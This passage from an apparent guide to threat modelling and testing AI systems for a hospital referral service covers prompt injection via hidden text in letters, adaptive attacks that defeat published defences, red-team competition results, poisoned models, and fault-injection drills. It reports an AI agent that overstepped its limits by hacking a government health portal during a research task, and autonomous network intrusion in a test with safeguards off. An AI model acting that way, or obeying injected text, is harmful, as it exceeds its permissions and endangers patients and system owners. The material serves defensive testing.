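| Classifier: turns vital signs into an urgency score | STRIDE with Microsoft's additions, or STRIDE-AI if the hospital trains the model | ATLAS | Drift and faulty instruments |
| Language-model assistant: sorts referral letters | OWASP's list for language models | An attack tree for each serious loss | Scanner faults and gaps in the workflow |
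| Agent: orders tests and changes records | MATRA's attack trees | OWASP's list for agents, and MAESTRO if agents deal with each other | Other people's agents |

A classifier takes structured inputs and returns a number, so most threats to it lie in its data and surrounding software, which STRIDE covers well. An assistant reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, the first item on OWASP's list. The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions, and an attack tree shows which permissions turn a successful injection into a loss. For all three systems, the losses on the hospital's list form the roots of the attack trees, and a threat matters if it can lead to one of those losses.

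### Where threats come from

A list of attacks does not tell a team who or what might set them off. At the hospital there are six sources to consider:

- Outsiders, such as a patient who wants an earlier appointment or a criminal who wants a ransom.
- Insiders, such as an administrator who can change the referral system's default label.
- Suppliers, who may be careless or dishonest, or may themselves fall victim to an attack.
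- Honest mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a page placed upside down in the scanner.
- The hospital's own AI agent, which may exceed its instructions while trying to carry out a task.
- Other people's agents, such as a GP's letter-writing tool that learns which phrases get patients seen sooner.

Van hamme and colleagues use a similar list from NIST, without separate entries for the two kinds of agent. They keep an adversary only if it has a credible motive and a way to reach the system. This saves time, since few foreign intelligence services, for example, would have a motive to attack a system that prioritises rheumatology patients. But the motive test can exclude a stranger's agent that has no motive to cause harm.

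In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Officials said the agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing OpenAI's message to the agency, reports that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through a public reporting page without a password.

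The threat to OpenAI came from its own agent, and the threat to the Australian government came from somebody else's. A threat model that listed only people who might hijack OpenAI's agent would have missed the first threat, because none of these accounts mentions a hijacker. An analyst asking who would want to attack a page of health statistics could reasonably have answered "nobody". When assessing threats from agents, a team should therefore ask only what the agents can reach. The hospital should expect agents to try its public forms, booking pages and file uploads, whatever their owners intended.

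A threat model should not rely on either the victim or the agent's owner to notice a breach quickly. The breach began on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity, according to Bot Mutiny's timeline. The government learned of it from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The prime minister called this "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Staff read the email the next day but first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

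### Ranking by cost, access and gain

Once a team has a long list of threats, it needs to rank them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) suggests comparing what an attack would cost the attacker with what it would bring in. A cheap and rewarding attack is likely. The team then combines likelihood with damage to estimate the risk, and pays for a defence only if the risk justifies its cost.

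Researchers usually build evasion attacks by computing a gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would shift the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers use much simpler tactics. They looked at a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which are fake login pages for stealing passwords. In July 2022, the system marked 9,174 screenshots as uncertain and passed them to analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion, and none showed signs that the attackers had used gradients. In 25 the attackers had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they had blurred the logo and in 20 they had cropped an image.

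The researchers admit that they cannot prove how any given page was made. Their sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. This excluded any page that fooled the detector completely, so the study may have missed the most skilled attackers.

Their account of Facebook's spam defences gives another reason to expect simple tactics. Facebook checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious behaviour, before a model examines the content. An image designed to fool the model doesn't help a spammer caught by an earlier check, and blocked spammers usually can't tell which check caught them. The hospital's patients get even less feedback, because they never see the label and learn only the date of their appointment.

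Counting an attacker's queries can also give a misleading idea of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, time and expertise limited the teams more than queries did. Four teams succeeded completely. One person needed 608 queries and 12 days. The winning pair needed only 320 queries but finished after 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did.

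Access is the subject of a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI models described what outsiders could reach. All six of the attacks that researchers study most were possible against some of their systems, so the academic threat models do apply. But they are often too generous to the attacker:

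- Researchers who study evasion often give the attacker full knowledge of the model. Only 4.1% of respondents reported enough public access for that, against 34.6% for evasion without such knowledge.
- Most black-box evasion attacks in the literature need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Far more allowed none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.
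- Most papers on poisoning and backdoors assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access theirs, although some took data from public sources.

However, an attacker can also poison a model before the final user adapts it, which does not require access to that user's data. Almost half of the respondents were exposed to this attack because they adapted models made by others, and the hospital is exposed to it too.

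The answers are self-reported and concern public access, so they provide little information about insiders. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey can't establish how exposed language-model assistants are to prompt injection, which an attacker may be able to carry out with a single letter.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of the ranking. A system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one type of attacker. The software then scores each attack by how feasible it is, how much damage it would do and how often it has succeeded in published research. In six trial applications, including an email security system, its rankings agreed well with experts' rankings. But the published success rates come from the generous conditions that Grosse and colleagues describe. *FRAME* also covers only attacks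 on machine learning, so it would not score a scanner fault at the hospital.

### When AI does the attacker's work

Both arguments depend on what attackers could afford in 2022 and 2023. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger defences than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

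The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows that the labour for a skilled intrusion can now cost less than a night in a hotel, but it does not establish that a member of the public could do the same to a defended hospital.

A simulation does not show how often real attackers work this way. After the test, the NCSC still told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

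The test weakens the reason for thinking that attackers prefer simple tactics, though it does not refute the claim itself. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that the main effort in sophisticated attacks was engineering the tool, rather than computing the changes to an input. AI models can now do much of that engineering, so these attacks may become easy enough to be a practical alternative to simple tactics such as blurring logos.

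MATRA rates the likelihood of an attack as moderate when the attacker has little ability and the route demands great skill but has no effective controls. If the same attacker can rent a capable AI model, the likelihood rises to high, even though nothing at the hospital has changed. Until there is better evidence, it would be prudent to rate every deliberate attacker one level more capable than they would be alone.

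Limits on access last longer, because a cheap AI model cannot send 1,000 queries to a system that accepts 50, or alter training data that it cannot reach. But a respondent who told Grosse and colleagues that outsiders had no access meant that the organisation granted none. An intruder could still break in cheaply and expose the model and its data. A threat should therefore stay on the list when there is "no public access", with the cost of a break-in added to the estimated cost of the attack.

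Making an attack easier can make small gains worth pursuing, though it does not increase the gains themselves. Few criminals would profit from delaying a stranger's referral, but a patient in pain has an obvious reason to spend five minutes trying to get an earlier appointment.

### Five threats to the referral service

The hospital can compare five threats: hidden text from patients who want faster appointments, a bad update from the supplier, a scanner that drops pages, a malicious insider who alters the sorting, and a poisoned language model. For each threat, the team estimates how many urgent letters would go unread for more than one working day. The figures below are invented, but a real team would need similar estimates. They assume that there are 250 working days a year and that nobody reads a sample of the other piles.

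| Threat | How often | Late urgent letters each time | Expected late letters a year | Worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad supplier update | Once in 2 years | 60 (3 a day for 4 weeks) | 30 | 540 (9 a day for 12 weeks) |
| Scanner fault | Once a year | 20 (1 a day for 4 weeks) | 20 | 60 (1 a day for 12 weeks) |
| Malicious insider | Once in 50 years | 40 (2 a day for 4 weeks) | 0.8 | 500 (2 a day for a year) |
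| Poisoned model | Once in 1,000 years | 500 (2 a day for a year) | 0.5 | 1,500 (6 a day for a year) |
| Patients' hidden text | 50 letters a year | Almost none | Almost none | Fewer than 10 |

The supplier's update ranks first by expected harm and the scanner second, and neither involves an attacker. Ranking by worst case instead moves the poisoned model from fourth to first and the scanner down to fourth. A backdoor can stay active for a year because ordinary accuracy tests usually miss it.

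Hidden text ranks last both times, although it is the most common event in the table and the cheapest of the three deliberate attacks to carry out. Each successful attack takes up three minutes of a clinician's time. Even if hidden text spread to one in ten non-urgent letters, clinicians would notice the pile of letters growing and could add reading time within about a week. The same text would rank much higher if it reached the emergency department's agent, which can order tests and change records.

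The chance of a poisoned model is the least certain number, because nobody has good data on it. If it were once in 10 years instead of once in 1,000, the expected harm would be 50 late letters a year and the poisoned model would come first in both rankings. The team should therefore record how much an estimate could change before it altered a decision. The update comes first or second either way, so the hospital could begin by testing each update on old letters before using it to sort new ones.

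Counting late letters also misses other losses. An insider who reads a neighbour's referral breaches confidentiality without delaying anyone, and in most hospitals this kind of snooping is probably more likely than sabotage. The team should rank threats to confidentiality in a separate table, because there is no obvious way to weigh a leaked letter against a late one.

Some defences work whether the fault comes from a backdoor, an insider or the scanner, so nobody has to identify the cause beforehand. If a poisoned model were misfiling six urgent letters a day, and clinicians read 30 letters a day from the other two piles, they would find at least one misfiled letter on about one day in four, and almost certainly within two weeks. If they then investigated and switched to reading every letter, the worst case would fall from 1,500 late letters to roughly 60.

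## Testing against deliberate attack

The hospital's ranking of threats is based on estimates. To find out whether an attack would work, the team can have people or programs act as the attackers, which is called red teaming. The team starts with text hidden in letters to the emergency department, where the assistant can act on what it reads.

### Turning a threat into a test

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team plans its work. As in STPA, the team starts from the harm, because tests that start from attack techniques are less likely to find problems that matter in practice. Testers may imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, since ordinary users run into failures too.

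The hospital's team writes down its plan before anyone attacks anything:

| Element | The hospital's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant order a test that nobody requested, or change a patient's record |
| Access | The attacker can send letters but cannot log in |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows which product the hospital uses and how it handles letters |
| Budget | Two weeks and 300 attempts |
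| Success criterion | The order or change appears in the records system |
| Environment | A copy of the service with the same settings and invented patients |
| Stopping rule | Use all 300 attempts, even after a success; halt if anything reaches the live system |

An attacker could open an account with the same supplier and rehearse there without the hospital noticing, so a budget of 300 letters is not too generous, even though no patient would send that many. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for planning a test, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's and what level of risk would be acceptable. The hospital should settle the acceptable level of risk before it sees the results.

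The team should count an attack as successful only if something happened in the records system. Many testers let another AI model judge the outputs, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack can fool the judge as well. The team should also count each kind of harm separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an average success rate of 57% across five attack tasks. One task was sending a harmless email and another was stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, so the average is a poor measure of the danger.

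The stopping rule keeps the team from stopping at its first success, which would show that the attack was possible but not how easy it was. It also keeps the team from making the service look secure by giving up early. The team attacks a copy of the service to protect patients. Some banks must let testers attack their live systems, but a false allergy entry in a real patient's record could kill someone.

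### What to attack, and who should attack it

Testing the model alone costs little, and a supplier can do it once for all its customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to the finished product. The product's filters and permissions may block an attack that works on the model alone, while faults in its ordinary software may help an attack succeed. In one operation, Microsoft's testers combined several weaknesses to extract users' private data. They would have missed this route if they had examined only the model.

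Full, white-box access saves testers time and can change the result. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. A defence that depends on secrecy may therefore perform better in a test without such access than it will after its design leaks.

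The same study compared entrants in an online contest with an automated search on 29 scenarios. Between them, the entrants succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries for each. The comparison favoured the entrants, because hundreds of them could attack a scenario that the search attacked once. Of the three entrants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

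| Choice | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Queries to the model | Permissions, filters, staff and ordinary software faults |
| Whole service | A realistic copy and staff time | A weak model hidden behind a control that someone later removes |
| Outside access | More attempts for each finding | Attacks by insiders or after a leak |
| Full access | The supplier's cooperation | How hard the attack would be for a real outsider |
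| Human team | Wages or prizes; hard to repeat | Tedious or difficult areas that people skip |
| Automated team | Computing and set-up; easy to repeat | Anything the attacking program is too weak to find |

Automated attackers have since become much stronger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while they attacked a model in 100 invented scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios when the agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, so a tester who used one of those models would have reported an almost perfect defence. When the agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted the first 150 attempts in only 87% of scenarios, and the full 320 attempts in 66%.

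These figures are for the model alone, because the researchers switched off Google's other defences. The attackers also tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model might be harder to manipulate if the action were plainly harmful.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

The easiest test to run replays a list of known attacks. Developers can train a model on the list, or build a filter that recognises its wording, without making the model any harder to fool with new wording. Lists also go out of date. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so any defence tested against that attack on that model would have scored perfectly. Their own attack, which used the model's replies to improve each new attempt, succeeded in 75% of cases.

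The study, published in October 2025, covered twelve defences. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter around the model, and some added a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the method most likely to work against each defence, adapted it, and succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The success rate against one specially trained model rose from 2% to 96%. A filter called PIGuard did better than most, but attacks on a Gemini model behind it still succeeded 71% of the time.

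Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results therefore don't show what resources a criminal would need for an attack. The tests also differed too much to rank the defences. GPT-5 Mini with a defence resisted attacks better than the headline result suggests, with attack success rates between 47% and 81%.

Later studies used weaker attackers and found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a program six rounds to improve each attack and let it see only which attempts succeeded. PIGuard had stopped every attack on a fixed list, but against the program its failure rate rose to 28% with one model and 4.6% with another. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average failure rate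 of several defences on a small model rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, on cases chosen for their vulnerability. Testers keep finding a gap, though its size depends on the model and the attacker's budget.

CAISI's testers, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, developed new attacks using some of an agent's tasks and measured them on others. This guards against attacks that work only on the examples used to write them. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The hospital could take the same precaution by writing its attacks using half of its test letters and measuring them on the rest.

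### What thousands of attackers found

Public competitions produce more ideas for attacks than one team can. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models in 44 simulated workplaces for a share of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. In one scenario, a user persuaded a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

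Every model broke its rules in every kind of task. Direct prompt injection worked in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect injection, which a referral letter could carry, worked in 27.1%. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks, and most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

The tools were simulated, an AI system judged each entry first, and the replayed attacks had already worked on at least one model. The results therefore show that skilled people can get past the defences, but they do not measure how often real hospitals would suffer attacks.

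*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 newer models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was about 3%, down from 27.1% in the earlier study, but the drop is not a reliable measure of progress because the scenarios, models and rules had all changed.

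Attackers could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Attackers also chose their own targets and spread their effort unevenly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from the differences between models that buyers can use such results to compare them. More capable models were not reliably safer, so the hospital should look at the attack results themselves.

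### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker has few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
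|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 300 attempts, a hospital would need to limit the success rate of each attempt to about one in 5,850.

The formula exaggerates the danger when some targets are much harder than others. CAISI repeated its five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, success would have been virtually certain. Repetition helped less because the success rates differed greatly between tasks. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one type of letter in 100 and never on the others. Its average success rate would be 1%, and would stay at 1%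 if the attacker sent the same letters again.

The formula is too optimistic when attackers learn from their failures. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 attempts in 87% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. If the attacker's rate of success had stayed constant, the model should have resisted all 320 attempts in about 74% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 66%. With 100 scenarios, the difference could partly be chance, but we would expect a difference like this if later attempts were better than earlier ones.

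The hospital can also lower an attacker's chance of success by blocking a sender after five suspicious letters. This limits k, the number of attempts, for that sender, but not for someone who practises the attack elsewhere. When many hospitals use the same product, their risks are linked, because an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Many designers respond to these results by assuming that some attack will eventually fool the model. David C sets out this view in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which calls language models "inherently confusable". The most important safeguards are therefore ordinary software rules that restrict the model's actions whatever text it has read. Under one simple rule, when a model reads someone's text, its permissions drop to those the operator would give that person.

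The hospital would never let the author of an outside letter order blood tests or edit records. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read such a letter cannot do so either. The team could split the assistant in two:

- The reader sees the letter but has no tools. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as symptoms and medicines chosen from lists.
- The orderer sees the form and the nurse's request but never the letter. It can propose tests from a short list, for the patient whose record is open, and a nurse approves each one.

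A hidden instruction could still make the reader fill in the form wrongly, so the nurse needs a link to the original letter. But the instruction could no longer get a test ordered or an allergy deleted.

The team can test these limits by replacing the model with a short program that requests every forbidden action, such as opening another patient's record or ordering a test that is not on the list. The surrounding software should refuse every request. The team does not have to guess which wording would fool the model, and the formula for repeated attempts does not apply, because a fixed rule gives the same result every time. The team should still look for bugs and for routes that bypass the rule.

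Evidence for this approach is encouraging but mixed. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading any outside text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. Ma and colleagues tested four designs that restrict an agent's actions, and three kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request, even against the adaptive program.

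The filters were much less effective when users made vague requests. When users told the agent to do whatever a document said, attacks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time on one model, compared with 17.3% when users fully specified the action. A nurse therefore takes a much larger risk by asking the assistant to "do what the letter asks" than by asking for a named blood test.

Restrictions also make a system less useful. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one design lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 18 to 25 percentage points on two of the models, while two other designs lowered it by at most 7 points. A design can also lose its value when someone adapts it to a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a simplified version of one design barely changed attackers' success, while another cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results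 apply to the researchers' own adaptations for agents that run computer commands, but they give the hospital good reason to test its own version.

Some designs still let a language model write the permission rules, and attackers can try to deceive that model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on the rule-writing model in a system called Progent. Progent's developers had reported that attackers succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. The hospital can avoid the problem by having people write the rules.

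Software can also check a model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a check in the application's own code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This check works well for a known secret, which software can recognise, but it would not catch a wrong urgency label.

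For this reason the referral service is harder to protect than the emergency department. Its assistant has no tools to remove, and the label it assigns can itself harm a patient. If GPs marked each referral's urgency on a form, the hospital could let the assistant raise that urgency but never lower it. Hidden text could then add letters to the urgent pile, where clinicians would see them, but could not move an urgent patient down. If no such rule is practical and the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

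### How tests go wrong in practice

Suppose the supplier gives the hospital a report of 500 attacks, none of which succeeded. The supplier chose the attacks and typed them straight into the model with its tools disconnected. The result may be accurate, but it does not cover scanned letters, the hospital's settings or the model's ability to order medical tests. The hospital should therefore choose for itself the goals and the parts to be tested, and the contract should give its testers the access they need.

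Weaknesses found in testing can also go unfixed. At Microsoft, the red team identifies weaknesses and product teams are responsible for fixing them, so someone has to check that each fix works. Feffer and colleagues suggest naming the person in charge of each fix and deciding how to evaluate it. Replaying the original attack once is not enough, because Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single replay will fail half the time even without a fix, but five replays in a row will all fail only about 3% of the time. The testers should also try new versions of the attack, in case the fix blocks only the original wording.

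Threat emulation playbooks, which are scripted exercises that reproduce a known attacker's steps, make retesting easier. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners, including a hospital company and several banks, have begun writing them for AI systems. One of the first scenarios covers prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and its code lets users swap in a different model. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating such exercises. The hospital could run a playbook after every supplier update. But a playbook is also a fixed list, so passing it would show only that old problems had not returned.

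Passing an attack test does not prove that a system is secure, because the attack may have been too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that failed because, in most set-ups, the attacking program never had a success to learn from. The paper says that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A useful report of a pass states who attacked, with what access and for how long. The result stops being valid when the model, the settings or the available attackers change.

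Critics think these failures are common enough to make much red teaming a performance. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found vague goals and no standard for reporting results. Some testers with limited time kept repeating whatever easily produced harmful outputs and left harder areas unexplored. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what went wrong. The researchers accept that red teaming can be useful, but conclude that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors, which gives companies a reason to do it whether or not it improves safety. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), current efforts focus too narrowly on flaws in models and neglect other tools needed for safety.

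Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism, but reply that good red teams attack complete products as real adversaries would and look for new kinds of harm that standard tests do not yet measure. One of their lessons is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". They are describing the products of their own employer, Microsoft, and the number of products tested does not show how many weaknesses the company removed. Still, the critics' evidence concerns vague scope and missing follow-up, and a buyer can check both. The hospital can ask its supplier for the test plan, the failures, the fixes and the retest results, because a bare statement that the system passed gives it very little to rely on.

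## Testing for outages, degraded data and recovery

The two highest-ranked threats to the referral service, a bad supplier update and a faulty scanner, can occur without an attacker, so a red team could easily miss them. The hospital's team has to cause these faults itself to see how the software and the staff respond.

### Causing the fault on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults in a system to test how it responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of systems in which language models exchange messages, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live service. Engineers can also repeat an injected fault to check whether a repair worked. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) describes a related practice, chaos engineering, in which engineers inject faults into large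 networked systems to find weaknesses before they cause real failures.

The hospital's team could run these tests on a copy of the referral service:

| Failure | Fault to inject | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the model or supplier | Block the connection to the supplier | Time until someone notices, and until manual reading starts | Letters go into the routine pile, or wait without an alarm |
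| Slow responses | Delay each reply by 60 seconds | Letters waiting at the end of each hour | The queue grows and nobody starts the fallback |
| Missing data | Remove the second page of 50 letters | How many of the 50 reach a person for checking | Incomplete letters get ordinary labels |
| Stale data | Send yesterday's letters again in place of today's | Time until someone spots the old dates | The daily count looks normal, so nobody investigates |
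| Drift | Replay letters from each recent month, including new templates | Share of urgent letters labelled urgent, by month | The share falls without an alarm |
| Silent change of model version | Swap in another version without telling the operators | Labels that change on a fixed set of old letters | Staff still don't know the next morning |
| Wrong outputs at normal speed | Change "urgent" to "routine" on 20 test letters | Time until someone finds each letter | A test letter is still in the routine pile after one working day |

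Slow responses are easy to underestimate. If 600 letters arrive over an eight-hour day, that is one every 48 seconds. A referral system that sends them one at a time and waits 60 seconds for each reply will process 480 and leave 120 behind, even though the supplier is online. The number of letters waiting, rather than a lost connection, should therefore trigger the fallback.

To detect a silent change of version, the team could keep 200 old letters whose correct labels clinicians have agreed, and run them through the assistant every morning. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the team first has to measure how many labels change on an ordinary day. The team can detect drift only by comparing the assistant's labels with clinicians' labels on recent letters, because the letters in the fixed set never change.

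A fault is hardest to notice when the system returns wrong outputs at normal speed. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) presents a tool that injects errors at any point inside a running language model. The hospital can't get inside its supplier's model, but it can change the labels the model returns. This tests whether anyone would notice the errors, which matters more to patients than how they arose.

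The emergency department's agent needs further tests because it depends on tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools, where it injects errors and delays, alters data, and drops messages without returning an error. The paper's main finding is its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", so the hospital should not assume that a larger model will cope better. The faults are modelled on publicly reported incidents, which are a biased sample, and the paper recommends the software for stress tests rather than certification.

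Testers also need a record of what each fault did. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks every injected delay in the log of the step it affected. The hospital could log when each letter arrived, when it got a label and when a person first opened it.

### From desk exercises to live drills

The cheapest test is a desk exercise, in which the people who would handle a failure talk through one. Suppose the supplier emails late on a Friday afternoon to say that the model will be unavailable from that night. The group works out who would read the email and who could take clinicians off other work on Monday. Central banks run exercises for many firms at once, but a hospital needs only a room and an afternoon. A desk exercise can reveal that nobody has the authority to start manual reading, though it can't show how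 fast clinicians would do it.

Shadow running suits planned changes, such as a new version of the model. The new version labels the same live letters as the current one, but staff act only on the current version's labels. Clinicians then read every letter on which the two disagree. The hospital would receive about 180 urgent letters in ten working days. If the new version marked as urgent every letter that the current one did, the hospital could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about one in 60 of the urgent letters that the current version catches. That could still mean one missed letter every three or four days. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the other letters, because the two versions may make the same mistake.

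In a failover drill, the hospital switches the service to its fallback and times each step: noticing the fault, deciding to act, getting readers to their desks and working through the letters. The hospital can run this drill live because reading by hand is slow but not dangerous in itself. The first drill should last half a day, and the hospital should turn the assistant back on if the readers have to leave for an emergency.

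Live testing is too dangerous when a fault could hurt someone before the testers can undo it. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), chaos engineering began at Netflix, where engineers caused failures in live systems. A hospital cannot do this with every fault. Testers should not put false labels on real patients' letters or delay the emergency department's agent while it handles a patient with suspected sepsis. They can still add letters about invented patients to the live routine pile, as long as they remove the letters before clerks book appointments.

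### Two days without the assistant

Suppose the drill shows that the four clinicians who take over can read 350 letters a day between them, because each can spare less than four and a half hours from other work. With 600 letters arriving each day, a two-day outage would leave this backlog:

2 × (600 − 350) = 500 letters

About 15 of them would be urgent. Once the assistant is back, suppose the supplier's usage limit lets the hospital process 700 letters a day. New letters take up 600 of those places, so the time to clear the backlog is:

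500 ÷ (700 − 600) = 5 days

Recovery time depends on spare capacity. If the hospital could process only 620 letters a day, it would take 25 days to clear the backlog, and at 600 a day it would never clear it.

Patients' waits also depend on the order in which staff read the letters. If staff read each day's new letters first, the last urgent letters in the backlog will wait at least five working days, but the tolerance is one day. If they always read the oldest letter first, the longest wait is just under one working day. This leaves little margin. The longest wait would exceed the tolerance if the outage lasted two and a half days or if staff read fewer than 300 letters a day.

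A separate route for urgent letters is safer. If GPs marked urgency on the referral form, staff could read the marked letters first. Even if GPs marked 100 letters a day, the clinicians could read them all that day and still have time for 250 others. Some urgent letters would arrive unmarked, so staff should read the rest in order of arrival.

### Restoring a known good version

To return to a known good version, the hospital needs a record of which model version, sorting instructions, scanning software and settings last passed a test together. It controls only some of these, and if the model's owner has withdrawn the old version, the hospital may have to go back to manual reading.

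An automated process can also undo a successful rollback. OpenAI (2026) describes how, on 25 July 2026, a configuration update disrupted an internal service that ChatGPT and other products needed for logins. Engineers reversed the update and restored service within an hour. But a bug kept them from properly blocking the bad configuration, and an automated process installed it again about an hour and a half later, causing a second outage. A restoration drill should therefore continue until the next automatic update has run.

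Protective systems can also interfere with recovery. Two days earlier, a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers had disrupted the same products (OpenAI, 2026). After service first recovered, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic started dropping traffic in other regions. Full recovery took nearly seven hours in all. The hospital could face a small version of this problem if it sent 500 waiting letters at once and hit the supplier's limits, so it should test a restart with a full queue.

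Restoring the software does not correct the labels it produced while it was faulty. Staff have to recheck every letter labelled since the system last passed a test. That could mean 12,000 letters and 600 hours of reading if tests are monthly, or about 600 letters and 30 hours if they are daily.

### Failures with a shared cause

The hospital might buy a second assistant as a backup. If each assistant is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%, which is less than an hour a year.

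Now suppose that a tenth of each assistant's failures have a cause that takes down both. The shared failures account for 0.1% of the time, and each assistant is down separately for another 0.9%. The total time when both are down is:

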